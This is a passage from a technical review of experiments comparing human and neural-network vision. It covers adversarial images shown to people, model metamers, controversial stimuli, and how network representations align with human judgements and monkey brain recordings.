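| Patterns: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns: network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns: guess the network's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns: "What is this?", 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static: match a label to one of eight pictures | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
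| Altered digits: choose among nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered corner: two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with altered surfaces: two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most when there are many labels. With 48 patterns and 48 labels, a person who guesses will match the network about once. The original scoring counted everyone with two or more matches, and half of those with exactly one, as agreeing with the network. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that blindfolded participants would score about 45% by this method. None of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on at least half of the patterns.

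Agreement was still well above chance, which Dujmović and colleagues attribute to educated guesses from superficial features. If colour and curvature ruled out all but ten of the 48 labels, guessing among those ten would give 10%, about what people scored. To test this, they took ten of the patterns and chose rival labels for objects with similar visible features. For example, the network classified a pattern containing a fluorescent orange curve as a volcano, and participants had to choose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Average agreement was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance, compared with 49.8% when the rival labels were random. The network chose from all 1,000 labels with more than 99% confidence. Similar rivals would presumably make little difference to people looking at a photograph of a real volcano, so the patterns seem to suggest a range of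 objects to people rather than one.

Agreement also depended on the choice of pictures. For each of ten classes, the team asked a separate group which evolved pattern looked most like the class and which looked least like it. New participants agreed with the network well above chance on the best patterns and below chance on the worst. The selection partly explains the low score, but the network was equally confident about both sets. The team then used gradient-based attacks on AlexNet and ResNet-18 to make static-like pictures, and agreement was not reliably above chance for any of them. Agreement had been higher for the static pictures in the earlier study, perhaps because many of them contain a small object-like shape near the centre, as Zhou and Firestone noticed.

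Zhou and Firestone compared the patterns to a cloud that looks like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog, and did not claim that people recognised the objects. People can tell looking like a dog from looking as if it is one, but a network that must choose from a fixed list cannot express the difference. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* asks whether people who could recognise such patterns would use them in their own categorising. The guessing experiments can't show whether they would, because even participants who were asked "What is this?" had to choose one of the labels.

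### A push at a glance

Most adversarial examples start from a photograph with an obvious subject, which usually determines a person's answer. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tried to weaken this influence by showing each photograph for only 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by ten frames of high-contrast noise. The 38 participants then had a little over two seconds to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage.

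The team attacked ten convolutional networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. Some of the ten had an extra first layer that blurs the outer part of a picture, as the eye does. The attack altered each photograph to make the networks assign it to the other class in its pair. It could change each pixel value by up to 32 out of 255, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. As a control, the team turned each change upside down before adding it to the photograph, which keeps the amount and texture of the change but breaks its alignment with the picture. The original changes fooled two other networks on 57 to 89% of the pictures, while the upside-down changes fooled them on no more than 1.5%.

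People also made more errors with the original changes than with the upside-down ones. Accuracy was lower with the original changes in 61 of 91 comparisons, with most participants contributing more than one comparison because they saw more than one pair of classes. Veerabadran and colleagues, including Elsayed, later analysed what appear to be the same data and estimated that errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

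In another test, both available answers were wrong. Participants might see an aeroplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog" and choose between "cat" and "dog". The budget was slightly larger, at 40 steps. For all three pairs, people chose the class the attack had aimed for more than half the time, though the bias was statistically reliable only in the faster answers. A change that merely spoiled the picture would not favour one wrong answer over the other, so this bias is stronger evidence than the rise in errors.

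Researchers need a correct answer from another source before they can call any of these answers a human error. Elsayed and colleagues used the label that people give with unlimited time, and their changes to the pictures rarely altered that label. But in a later test of the cat and dog pictures with no time limit, 50 people got 13.5% of the attacked pictures wrong, compared with 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that changes this large may cover the parts of a picture that distinguish the two animals. Some of the effect found when people see the pictures only briefly could have the same cause.

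### Choosing between two altered pictures

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used smaller image changes. They made these changes by attacking an ensemble of networks, altering each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a given class. Both versions showed the same object, so participants could not base their choice on the object alone. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three main experiments.

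The experiments covered for one another's weaknesses:

- **Same class.** Participants chose the more cat-like of two pictures of a cat, one that the attack had made more cat-like to the networks and one that it had made less so. The question is natural, but the attack might simply have sharpened one picture and blurred the other.
- **Mirrored control.** The photograph showed something other than a cat. The attack pushed one version towards "cat", and the other version had the same change mirrored left to right. The pushed versions did look more distorted, but a further control suggested that people were not choosing by distortion.
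- **Two targets.** The attack pushed one version towards "cat", for example, and the other towards "truck". When the question changed from "more cat-like" to "more truck-like", people's choices changed too, which neither sharpness nor distortion can explain. The weakness here is the odd question, since participants might have to say which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

Averaged over the four budgets, the attack shifted choices by 3 to 5 percentage points in the same-class experiment and by 5 to 7 points in the other two. At the smallest budget in the two-target experiment, people chose the predicted picture 52% of the time, while a network not used to design the attack chose it 85.3% of the time. If an observer guesses whenever the change has no effect, the change decided 4% of the human answers and about 71% of the network's.

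This effect is reliable, but participants still made few errors when they had to name single pictures, even at a budget of 16. The effect shows that the changes contain information about the target class that people can use, which counts against the idea that attacks work entirely through patterns people can't perceive. The pictures that most influenced another network also tended to influence people more, but the rank correlations were weak, from 0.13 to 0.29.

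The team also compared attacks on a convolutional network with attacks on a vision transformer of about the same accuracy. When people chose directly between the two, they found the transformer's pictures more like the target class. The transformer had a slightly higher shape bias (46.9% compared with 41.7%), and its changes followed the edges in the photograph more closely. But both kinds of attack influenced people, so the effect does not depend on an architecture that resembles the visual cortex. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images.

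### Seeing another object

Much larger effects appeared when researchers attacked adversarially trained networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used four versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at Euclidean budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They used projected gradient descent to alter photographs of animals, mostly within a Euclidean distance of 30. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds with no noise afterwards. They then chose, without a time limit, among dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.

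Attacks on the ordinary network hardly affected people's answers, even at a distance of 30. At the same distance, attacks on the network trained with a budget of 3 led people to give answers that didn't match the original photograph's class about 90% of the time. When these attacks aimed for a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. The team corrected these figures for careless answers, which they estimated from trials with plain blue circles and triangles.

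Random changes of the same size had no such effect. Gaziv and colleagues estimated that people recognise objects reliably after random changes of up to 30. Size alone therefore can't be the cause, but random noise is as weak a test for people as it is for networks.

As a more demanding control, the team blended each photograph with a real photograph from the target class until the result was a distance of 30 from the original. Typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart, so the mixture is roughly 23% target and 77% original. People chose the target class no more often than they did for unaltered photographs, whereas a change of the same size computed from the network often leads them to choose it.

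The attack also worked on photographs from other sources. Participants gave the intended answer 51% of the time for new photographs of the same kinds of animal and 55% of the time for arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media. They did so 70% of the time when the attack started from pure noise, although many of those pictures were unconvincing. Participants had to choose one of nine animals, so a vague resemblance may have been enough. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

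Non-robust features may explain the difference between the networks. Adversarial training discourages a network from using them, so an attack has to alter more robust features, many of which people also use. This fits the earlier finding that attacks on adversarially trained networks transfer especially well to other networks. Attacks also affected people more when the network was trained with a budget of 3 rather than 1, but a training budget of 10 brought no further increase.

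People were still more stable than the networks. For a fair comparison, Gaziv and colleagues tested the altered pictures on a second adversarially trained network, which had different starting weights and which they had not attacked. The changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as they disrupted this network. The test may also underestimate how sensitive people are, because a network that modelled human vision better might find smaller changes that work.

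### Did the people make a mistake?

Gaziv and colleagues call the effective changes "wormholes" between categories, and call the sensitivity that these changes exploit a "bug" in human vision. "Bug" implies that people gave the wrong answer, but whether they did depends on what the altered pictures show. A distance of 30 allows a large change. Spread evenly, it moves every pixel value by about 20 of the 255 steps. Concentrated in a square 58 pixels wide, about 7% of the picture, it could change every value by 30% of the full range, which is enough to paint in a small object at moderate contrast. The average distance in the 2013 attack on AlexNet was about 2.5, one twelfth as large.

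If an altered photograph of a dog looks like a bird, "bird" is a reasonable answer, just as "1" is for a 7 whose bar has been erased. A network that also answers "bird" agrees with people, so the picture is not an adversarial example for that network. The network also satisfies perceptual continuity, since the two pictures no longer look alike, and fails only local stability, at a distance of 30.

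The evidence favours this reading over a momentary error. Mistakes caused by a hurried glance should become rarer with more viewing time, but 800 milliseconds helped little. That is still much shorter than careful inspection, however. In another test, the attack targeted two classes at once, such as frog and bird, and people often reported one or the other, as we would expect if the pictures contained visible features of both.

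The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of features shared by people and networks than of fragility in human perception. An ordinary network and an adversarially trained one can both classify photographs well, but only the second was a useful guide to what people would see. This supports Davis's view that the result is a hopeful sign for adversarial training. The result does not show that the network's vision matches human vision in general, because the network may also respond to changes that don't affect people's perception, as Gaziv and colleagues acknowledge.

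Whether people are locally stable also depends on how far the altered image is from the original. At a distance of about 3, the most that Veerabadran's smallest budget allows on a photograph of the usual size, people's choices shifted by about two percentage points. At a distance of 30, most people reported a different animal.

### Do people notice ordinary attacks?

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) tested a new training method and also asked people to identify pictures altered by attacks. People almost always missed the smallest changes, but they fairly consistently detected changes with a budget of 4.8, apparently on the 255-step scale. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8 steps, so researchers cannot safely assume, as they often do, that people can't see the changes made by standard attacks at that strength.

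In some famous examples, the change to the image is too small for people to see on a screen. Elsayed and colleagues note that the change in a well-known picture of a panda, which a network labels a gibbon, is too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. A screen may therefore show exactly the same picture before and after the attack, so the fact that people still see a panda doesn't show which features they use to recognise one.

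Whether people notice a change is also separate from whether it influences their choices, so a survey of what they can detect cannot replace an experiment on what they recognise. People may notice a change and dismiss it as noise, as they usually did with the large changes in Elsayed's experiment when they had enough time. The result at a budget of 2 suggests that a change may also influence a choice even when people would probably miss it. Veerabadran and colleagues found no sign that more conspicuous changes had larger effects.

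### Performance and competence

People and networks may have similar abilities even when they give different answers. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. A fluent speaker may say "swimmed" by accident or lose track of a very long sentence despite knowing the relevant grammar.

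A better test can show whether a failure reflects missing knowledge. Babies look longer at an object that appears to float, so they know something about gravity and drop their toys because they control their hands poorly. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tract is unsuited to speech, so researchers taught one chimpanzee, Nim, sign language. Nim learned some words but not the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees and humans really differ in their ability to learn language.

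Firestone proposes three rules for comparing people and machines fairly: give machines human limits, give people machine limits, and adapt the task to each. Human vision, for example, is sharp only near the centre of gaze, while a network receives the whole picture in equal detail. A network must also choose from a fixed list of labels, while people can usually say that a picture shows nothing. When Zhou and Firestone restricted people to a fixed list of labels too, much of their apparent disagreement with networks about meaningless patterns disappeared.

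Others have raised the same concern about different tests. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction to language models, and *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work showing that incidental demands of a task can hide a model's abilities. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics often measure machines against an inflated idea of human ability. The assumption that small changes never affect people is a good example, since hardly anyone had tested it before 2018.

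Dujmović and colleagues reply that limits on human eyesight cannot be the main explanation. The same algorithm produced some patterns that people could match to the network's label and others that they could not, and there is no reason to think that only the second group relied on detail people cannot see. Networks also fail when an object's colour or pose changes, even though people see these changes and ignore them.

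The fixed list of labels can explain why a network calls a meaningless pattern a bagel, since no correct label was available, but not why it calls a photograph of a dog an ostrich, since the list included the right kind of dog.

Elsayed's experiment comes close to the fair test that Firestone later recommended. Some of the networks received blurred pictures, as people do, and people saw the pictures only briefly, which made their task more like a network's single pass. The attack still fooled the two further networks on more than half of the pictures, while raising human errors by only 4 to 9 points. Part of that gap may remain because the team designed the attack on networks similar to those two. In Gaziv's experiment, adversarial training, which changes what a network learns rather than the test conditions, narrowed the gap much further. This suggests that ordinary networks differ from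 people in competence as well as performance.

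## Synthetic images that test for agreement

Ordinary test photographs cannot show which of two accurate classifiers is more like human vision, because both are right on most of them whatever features they use. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) describe how a network could tell pets from wild animals by traces of the camera, since owners tend to photograph their pets with phones and professionals tend to photograph wild animals with better cameras. Such a network might match people's labels more often than one that relies on the animals themselves. The Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026) summarises a later review by Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte, which makes the general point that neural networks are so flexible that very different models can seem equally consistent with the data.

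Sketches and distorted photographs are a harder test, but they aren't designed to make particular models fail or disagree. Researchers can compute two kinds of picture for that purpose. A model metamer is a picture that one network can barely distinguish from a given photograph. A controversial stimulus is a picture that two networks confidently assign to different classes. Researchers then ask people what they see in these pictures.

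### Pictures that a network cannot tell apart

Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths look the same colour if they excite the eye's receptors equally. Vision scientists call such a pair metamers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the equivalent for neural networks:

1. Show the network a photograph and record the responses A of all the units in one layer.
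2. Start a new picture from random noise and record the same layer's responses A′.
3. Calculate the mismatch, ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖.
4. Keep the network fixed and change the picture's pixels slightly in the direction that reduces the mismatch. Repeat this 24,000 times.
5. Discard the picture unless its responses match far better than those of randomly paired photographs and the network gives it the photograph's class.
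6. Ask people what the picture shows.

Suppose a picture has two pixels and the layer records only their sum. The original is (0.2, 0.8), with a sum of 1, and the starting noise is (0.5, 0.4), with a sum of 0.9. Gradient descent raises both pixels equally, to (0.55, 0.45). The sums now match, but the original's contrast is missing because the layer never recorded it. Later layers receive only this layer's output, so they cannot recover the contrast.

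Jacobsen and colleagues' method of matching class scores, described earlier, could start from a second photograph, whose object was still visible in the final image. Noise contains no object, so if people recognise a dog in an image generated from noise, the information must have come from the network's responses.

The test requires people to give the metamer the same name as the original, but they need not find the two pictures identical. Most of these networks learned only to name things, and a person can tell two photographs of the same dog apart and still name both correctly. A network that fails ignores differences that matter to human recognition. Passing proves much less, as Feather and colleagues point out, because a program that copied its input unchanged would pass without recognising anything.

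### Recognition from layer to layer

Feather and colleagues made metamers of 400 photographs from 16 categories. They tested five standard networks trained on ImageNet and five trained on larger collections. Participants took the same kind of 300-millisecond, 16-icon test as the children in Huber and colleagues' study. People could recognise metamers from the early layers, which closely resembled the photographs. Recognition fell from layer to layer and was close to guessing for the last layers, where many metamers looked like static. The networks still classified these metamers as they had classified the photographs.

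The results for hearing were similar. The team trained two networks to identify the word in the middle of a two-second speech recording, and asked listeners to pick that word from a list of 793. Late-layer metamers sounded like noise to people, but the networks still identified the word.

Two explanations from earlier comparisons, training on class names and weak reliance on shape, do not account for this. Metamers from the last layers of networks trained without labels were just as hard to recognise. Training on repainted photographs makes networks rely more on shape, but it did not make their metamers easier to recognise. A network can therefore have a human-like shape bias and still be insensitive to differences that people need in order to recognise an object.

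Adversarial training made the metamers of visual networks easier to recognise, but training with random changes of the same size did not. Late-layer metamers from every network the team tested were still harder to recognise than photographs.

More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 25 adversarially trained visual networks, the rank correlation between robustness and metamer recognisability was 0.31, which was not statistically significant, though a sample this small could easily miss a moderate relationship. A comparison of two modified versions of AlexNet is more informative. One blurs its internal signals before discarding part of them, the remedy that Azulay and Weiss discussed for one-pixel shifts. The other begins with filters modelled on the primary visual cortex and has noise added to their responses during training. Both were about equally robust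 to attack, but the network with blurring had much more recognisable metamers, mainly in its middle layers.

A network can be robust without having recognisable metamers, because adversarial training uses only images that differ slightly from a photograph. The network may still give the same answer for a photograph and for a very different image, such as static, so any improvement in its metamers is a side effect of the training.

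### Failures that belong to one network

If all networks differed from people in the same way, they should recognise one another's metamers. Feather and colleagues tested this by showing each network's metamers to the others. The other networks generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers of an ordinary ResNet-50, but did better with those of adversarially trained networks. Across 219 layers from many visual networks, people also had difficulty recognising the metamers that other networks recognised poorly.

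Much of what a late layer discards is therefore peculiar to that network. Part of what separates each network from people also separates it from other networks, including those with similar accuracy. This resembles Nakkiran's finding that some attacks exploit bugs in a single network. It also suggests that adversarial training helps by removing some of these peculiarities.

*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) optimises one picture for several networks, switching between them every few steps. With a suitable procedure, the late-layer metamers became recognisable. The paper attributes this to features that the networks share because the task requires them. Part of the effect may have a simpler cause, since each extra network adds responses that the picture has to match and so leaves it less freedom to differ from the original.

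People might also have peculiarities of this kind. Nobody can test this directly, because we can't compute a metamer for an individual's brain. Feather and colleagues reply that several changes to training and architecture greatly reduced the peculiarities in networks, so a recognition system need not have so many. That is a good reason to try removing them from networks, but only indirect evidence that people lack them.

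### Which metamers does a search find?

A late layer usually has an enormous number of metamers for each photograph, and a search returns only a few. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, argue that earlier studies disagreed mainly because they searched in different ways. They write the quantity to minimise as

$$\frac{\|g(x_t)-g(x)\|}{\|g(x_t)\|} + \lambda R(x),$$

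where g gives the layer's responses, x_t is the original picture and x is the picture being changed. The extra term R expresses a preference among the possible metamers, and λ sets its weight. Without the extra term, the search only matches the responses. If R penalises fine detail, the results look more natural. If R rewards visual difference from the original, the search looks for the metamers least like it.

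Participants saw each image made without the extra term beside the original photograph and the noise from which the search had started, and chose which of the two it resembled more. For ResNet-50, they chose the original 5% of the time with ordinary training and 99.5% of the time after adversarial training. The second figure is consistent with Feather's finding that such metamers remain hard to recognise, because people need only a faint trace of the photograph to choose it over the noise but need more to name the object.

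When Nanda and colleagues generated images with a preference for visual difference, they could make almost any network seem to have little in common with people, even an adversarially trained one. They estimated visual difference with LPIPS, a formula based on the responses of trained networks. LPIPS gave much the same ranking of the networks as people's choices did, but it selected the original for only 54% of the adversarially trained ResNet-50's pictures, compared with 99.5% for people. Scores that rely on LPIPS alone should therefore be treated as rankings.

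The search can also make networks look better. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses a gradient-free method to find pictures that produce nearly the same response in a layer as the original photograph. For late layers of ordinary networks, other networks classified these pictures far more accurately than metamers, even though the pictures were farther from the originals. No people judged the pictures in that comparison, but the result suggests that static is only one kind of picture that produces nearly the same response in a late layer as a photograph. Samples of a network's perceptual manifold raised a similar problem because they also depended on where the search began.

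The percentage of metamers that people recognise therefore depends on both the network and the search method. Researchers can use it to rank networks if they keep the method the same. It does not measure what share of all the pictures a network confuses with a photograph would be recognisable to people.

### Making two models disagree

Golan and colleagues used handwritten digits to compare nine models of recognition. Take models A and B and the digits 3 and 7. The search looks for a picture that A confidently calls a 3 but not a 7, and that B confidently calls a 7 but not a 3. Its score is the weakest of the four judgements:

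$$\min\{\,p_A(3),\ 1-p_A(7),\ p_B(7),\ 1-p_B(3)\,\}$$

If A gives 0.95 to "3" and 0.02 to "7", and B gives 0.90 to "7" and 0.04 to "3", the score is 0.90. If both models classify the image as a 3, B's low probability for "7" keeps the score low. The search starts from noise and follows the slope of this score upwards. Each model gives every digit a separate probability, so it can give them all low probabilities when a picture contains no digit.

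A controversial stimulus is an image that two models classify differently. Unlike an adversarial attack, it doesn't rely on the assumption that a change has left the object recognisable, because at least one of the models must be wrong whatever people see. Both may be wrong, as Kriegeskorte, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, explains in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*: people may see nothing at all in a picture that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7.

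That usually happened when Golan and colleagues paired ordinary classifiers. It happened even with a classifier whose training included many non-digits, much as adding fooling pictures to the training set had failed to protect Nguyen's digit classifier. Thirty people then rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 controversial pictures and 100 ordinary ones. A generative model predicted their ratings best. It has a separate network for each digit, trained to produce examples of that digit, and it chooses the digit whose network best accounts for the picture.

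A second experiment, with 60 people, used small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 and seven models. The model that best predicted people's judgements was a hybrid, trained both to classify photographs and to estimate how probable an image is. Two adversarially trained networks came next, ahead of the ordinary ones. In both experiments, other people's judgements predicted a person's judgements better than any model did.

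Kriegeskorte takes the results as evidence that human vision combines fast classification with generative processes, which test what could have produced an image. The hybrid did better than an ordinary network of the same architecture, which supports this view. But the hybrid also adjusts its input over 20 steps before answering, so the two differ in more than their training. On the controversial photographs alone, the hybrid was not reliably better than the adversarially trained networks. A simple generative model that did well on digits came last on photographs. The experiments favour particular generative models but do not show that generative models in general are closer to human vision.

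The ranking also depends on the choice of pictures, about 88% of which were controversial in each experiment. On ordinary digits, the generative models predicted people's judgements less well than ordinary classifiers did, and on ordinary photographs the best model was a network first trained on ImageNet. If most pictures had been ordinary, a different model would have ranked first. In the second experiment, participants knew that every picture contained a hint of some category and could earn a bonus for finding it. Their ratings therefore partly measure what a picture resembles, which is weaker than recognising an object in it.

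### Robust classifiers against one another

Many controversial pictures look like noise to people, and there is no reason to expect a classifier trained only on objects to handle noise as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by searching among the outputs of BigGAN, a network trained to generate ImageNet-like pictures. BigGAN turns 128 random numbers and a mixture of classes into a picture. The search tested 22 settings at a time and used the best to choose the next 22, for up to 500 rounds.

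The team tested four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L. Under strong attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 4/255, they classified 42 to 62% of test photographs correctly. For each of the six possible pairs of classifiers, the team used eight classes, including lion, golden retriever, garbage truck and race car. There are 56 ways to assign a different class to each classifier in a pair. The team kept the three most controversial pictures for each assignment in each pair, 1,008 in all.

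Sixty participants each judged 168 pictures with no time limit, and ten people saw each picture. They chose between the two classes and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The team also tested 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures.

| Prediction of a participant's choice | Correct |
|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers, on pictures made to oppose it to another | 48.6–51.3% |
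| Majority of the other participants, on the same pictures | 85.0–86.8% |
| Each of the four classifiers, on pictures made with the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further classifiers, average | 67.3% |
| One other participant, average | 81.3% |

The 50% average in the first row follows from the design, so it isn't evidence of failure. The two classifiers in a pair always give opposite answers, and the participant must choose one of those answers. Each choice therefore agrees with exactly one classifier, and the pair's two scores add up to 100%. Each classifier appears in three pairs with equal numbers of pictures, so the four scores must average 50% however people answer.

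Individual scores could vary. A classifier that matched people well would have beaten all three others, and if it had scored 86%, the others would have averaged 38%. Reznik and colleagues confirmed this by simulating participants who followed one classifier's preferences, and that classifier scored 85.5 to 87.9%. In the real experiment, no classifier stood out, and participants did not reliably favour either classifier in any pair. This also held for the pictures on which all ten people agreed, so uncertain answers do not explain the lack of a winner.

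An even split is possible even if all four classifiers usually agree with people. Suppose two classifiers each differ from people on one generated picture in a thousand, and never on the same one. A perfect search for disagreements between them would return only those rare pictures, and each classifier would agree with people on about half of them. The search in this study could examine up to 11,000 pictures in a single run, so it could find disagreements even if they were rare.

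A measure that includes confidence is less constrained, because a classifier that is right half the time can still be more confident when it is right. On this measure, which runs from −1 to 1, ResNet-101 scored 0.10 and ConvNeXt-L scored 0.15. Both scores were reliably above zero but far below the agreement among people. The other two classifiers' scores were not reliably above zero.

### The classifiers that nobody targeted

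The scores on pictures made for other classifiers are better evidence of a general difference, because the design does not fix their average. The 17 further classifiers scored between 60.7% and 73.2%. They agreed with an individual participant 14 percentage points less often than another participant did. Their agreement with people exceeded the 50% expected by chance by a little over half as much as people's agreement with one another did. They agreed with one another no more than they agreed with people, 67.2% of the time on average, which fits Feather's finding that many failures are specific to a single network.

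The selection still puts these classifiers at some disadvantage, because every picture had misled at least one robust classifier, and classifiers with similar training may share some of its errors. The pictures weren't selected to mislead people. Testing both on randomly chosen BigGAN mixtures would show how much of the 14-point gap comes from the selection. The gap doesn't estimate how often robust classifiers and people disagree about pictures in general.

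Among the 17 networks, neither size, ordinary accuracy nor robust accuracy reliably predicted agreement with people. But all had undergone adversarial training, so the study cannot show whether this training improves agreement. Golan's and Feather's experiments suggest that it does, as do the large shifts in people's answers that Gaziv and colleagues produced with adversarially trained networks. Gaziv's and Reznik's results are compatible because Gaziv's attack relied on features that a network and people share, while Reznik's search looked for pictures on which two networks disagree.

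Reznik and colleagues attribute the disagreement to adversarial training covering only small changes to an image. Changing every pixel value by 4/255 moves a photograph by a Euclidean distance of only about 6, and the training does not directly constrain where the boundary between "lion" and "garbage truck" lies beyond that distance.

### From odd pictures to ordinary vision

People rarely need to name images like a mixture of a lion and a garbage truck, so a model could fail these tests and still describe everyday vision well. But Golan and colleagues argue that a model's answers on images unlike its training data reveal the assumptions it uses to generalise, and that these assumptions must match people's if the model is to explain human vision.

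How far this argument holds depends on why a model gives a strange answer. The network that sorts animals by traces of the camera would classify a lion photographed with a phone as a pet. A search that found this picture would expose a feature that the network uses on all its photographs. Another network might rely on outlines in every photograph but respond arbitrarily to static because training never constrained its answers on such images, and its failure on static would not show which features it uses on photographs.

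The second explanation is less likely for pictures that people can name consistently, like most of Reznik's, though a strange mixture may still be unlike anything in the training data. A more direct check would be to identify the pattern that caused the strange answer and remove it from ordinary photographs. If accuracy on them falls, the network was using the pattern.

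## Representations and brain recordings

Two systems can give the same answer for different reasons, so researchers also compare what happens inside them before they answer. A network's representation of a picture is the list of its units' responses at some layer. A brain's representation, in these studies, is the list of firing rates that electrodes record at several places in the brain while an animal looks at the picture.

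Most of the recordings below come from the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of macaque monkeys. IT is the last stage of the pathway that primates use to identify objects, so it is the brain area that most closely corresponds to the last layers of a classifier.

### Comparing two lists of responses

A layer may have thousands of units and a recording only ten sites, and no unit corresponds to any particular site. One way round this is regression. Researchers show the same photographs to the monkey and the network, then look for weights w that turn the network's responses φ(x) into the firing rate r(x) at one site. A common method, ridge regression, minimises

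$$\sum_x \big(r(x) - w\cdot\varphi(x)\big)^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2,$$

where the last term keeps the weights small. The researchers then use the weights to predict the site's response to new photographs. The score is usually the correlation between predicted and measured responses, or its square.

The other common method compares similarities and needs no fitting. Suppose a network layer has two units, which respond (3, 4) to a picture of a dog, (4, 3) to a cat and (0, 5) to a bus. Three sites in a monkey's cortex respond (1, 2, 2), (2, 1, 2) and (0, 3, 0) to the same pictures. The network gives two numbers per picture and the cortex gives three, so we cannot compare their responses directly. But within each system, we can calculate the cosine similarity between any two pictures, which is the sum of the products of their responses divided by the product of the two response vectors' magnitudes.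 For the dog and the cat in the network, this is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3)/(5 × 5), or 0.96.

| Pair | Similarity in the network | Similarity in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Dog and bus | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Cat and bus | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The two columns have the same order, and their correlation is above 0.99. Three pairs are too few to draw a conclusion from, but 1,000 pictures give 499,500 pairs.

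The choice of measure can change which pair counts as most similar. *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) uses cosine similarity, which ignores the overall strength of the responses. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) uses the sum of products without dividing by the lengths. On that measure, the dog and the cat score 24, and the dog and the bus score 20. If the bus made both units respond twice as strongly, the dog and the bus would score 40 and become the most similar pair.

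Neither method identifies which features produce a match. If the dog and the cat both stood on grass and the bus on a road, a network that responded only to the background could produce much the same table as a cortex that responded to the animals.

### The odd one out

People's judgements show which things they find similar, even though people can't supply a list of unit responses as a network can. In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. In the THINGS dataset, 12,340 people made 4.70 million such choices about pictures of 1,854 objects. To get a network's choice, researchers find the most similar pair among the three objects in its table and take the remaining object as the odd one out. The network above would pick the bus.

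The odd-one-out task has no correct answer, and people often disagree. If 25 people see the same three objects and split 15, 6 and 4, no fixed prediction can match more than 60% of them. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), by Muttenthaler and colleagues, gives 67.22% as the highest accuracy that any model could reach on THINGS, based on 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets. Guessing would score 33.3%, so a network that scores 50% has covered about half the distance from guessing to the ceiling.

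Muttenthaler and colleagues found that a network's agreement with people depended much more on its training data and training objective than on its size and architecture, which made almost no difference. Networks represented some concepts well, such as animals and food, and others poorly, such as objects connected with royalty or sport.

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner and colleagues simulated 20 million choices by one network and fitted a small set of dimensions to them, as others had done with the human choices. Both sets of dimensions mixed visual properties with meaning, but visual properties dominated in the network and meaning dominated in people.

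This difference is limited evidence about recognition. A person can group a crown with a throne because kings use both, but nobody needs to know that to recognise either. Training a network to name objects does little to make it represent the two as similar. The network could therefore disagree with people about the odd one out while using the same outlines and parts as they do to identify all three objects. Researchers have since trained networks on people's odd-one-out choices, for example in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), so agreement on the task depends on training as well as vision.

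### Better classifiers and worse predictions

For some years, networks that classified photographs more accurately also better predicted responses in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. This suggested that IT's function is to recognise objects, and that engineers would produce better models of the brain simply by improving their classifiers.

In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023), Linsley and colleagues found that the trend had reversed. In three sets of recordings, the networks that were most accurate on ImageNet predicted IT less well than some less accurate ones. Using maps of which parts of a picture drove the neurons, they also found that the networks relied on different parts, and that this mismatch grew with accuracy. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) extends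 the argument beyond these recordings.

The result fits what we would expect from the non-robust-feature experiments. Once a network has learned the patterns that people and monkeys use, it can become more accurate only by finding others. The result does not prove this explanation, because the most accurate networks also differ from older ones in architecture, size and training data.

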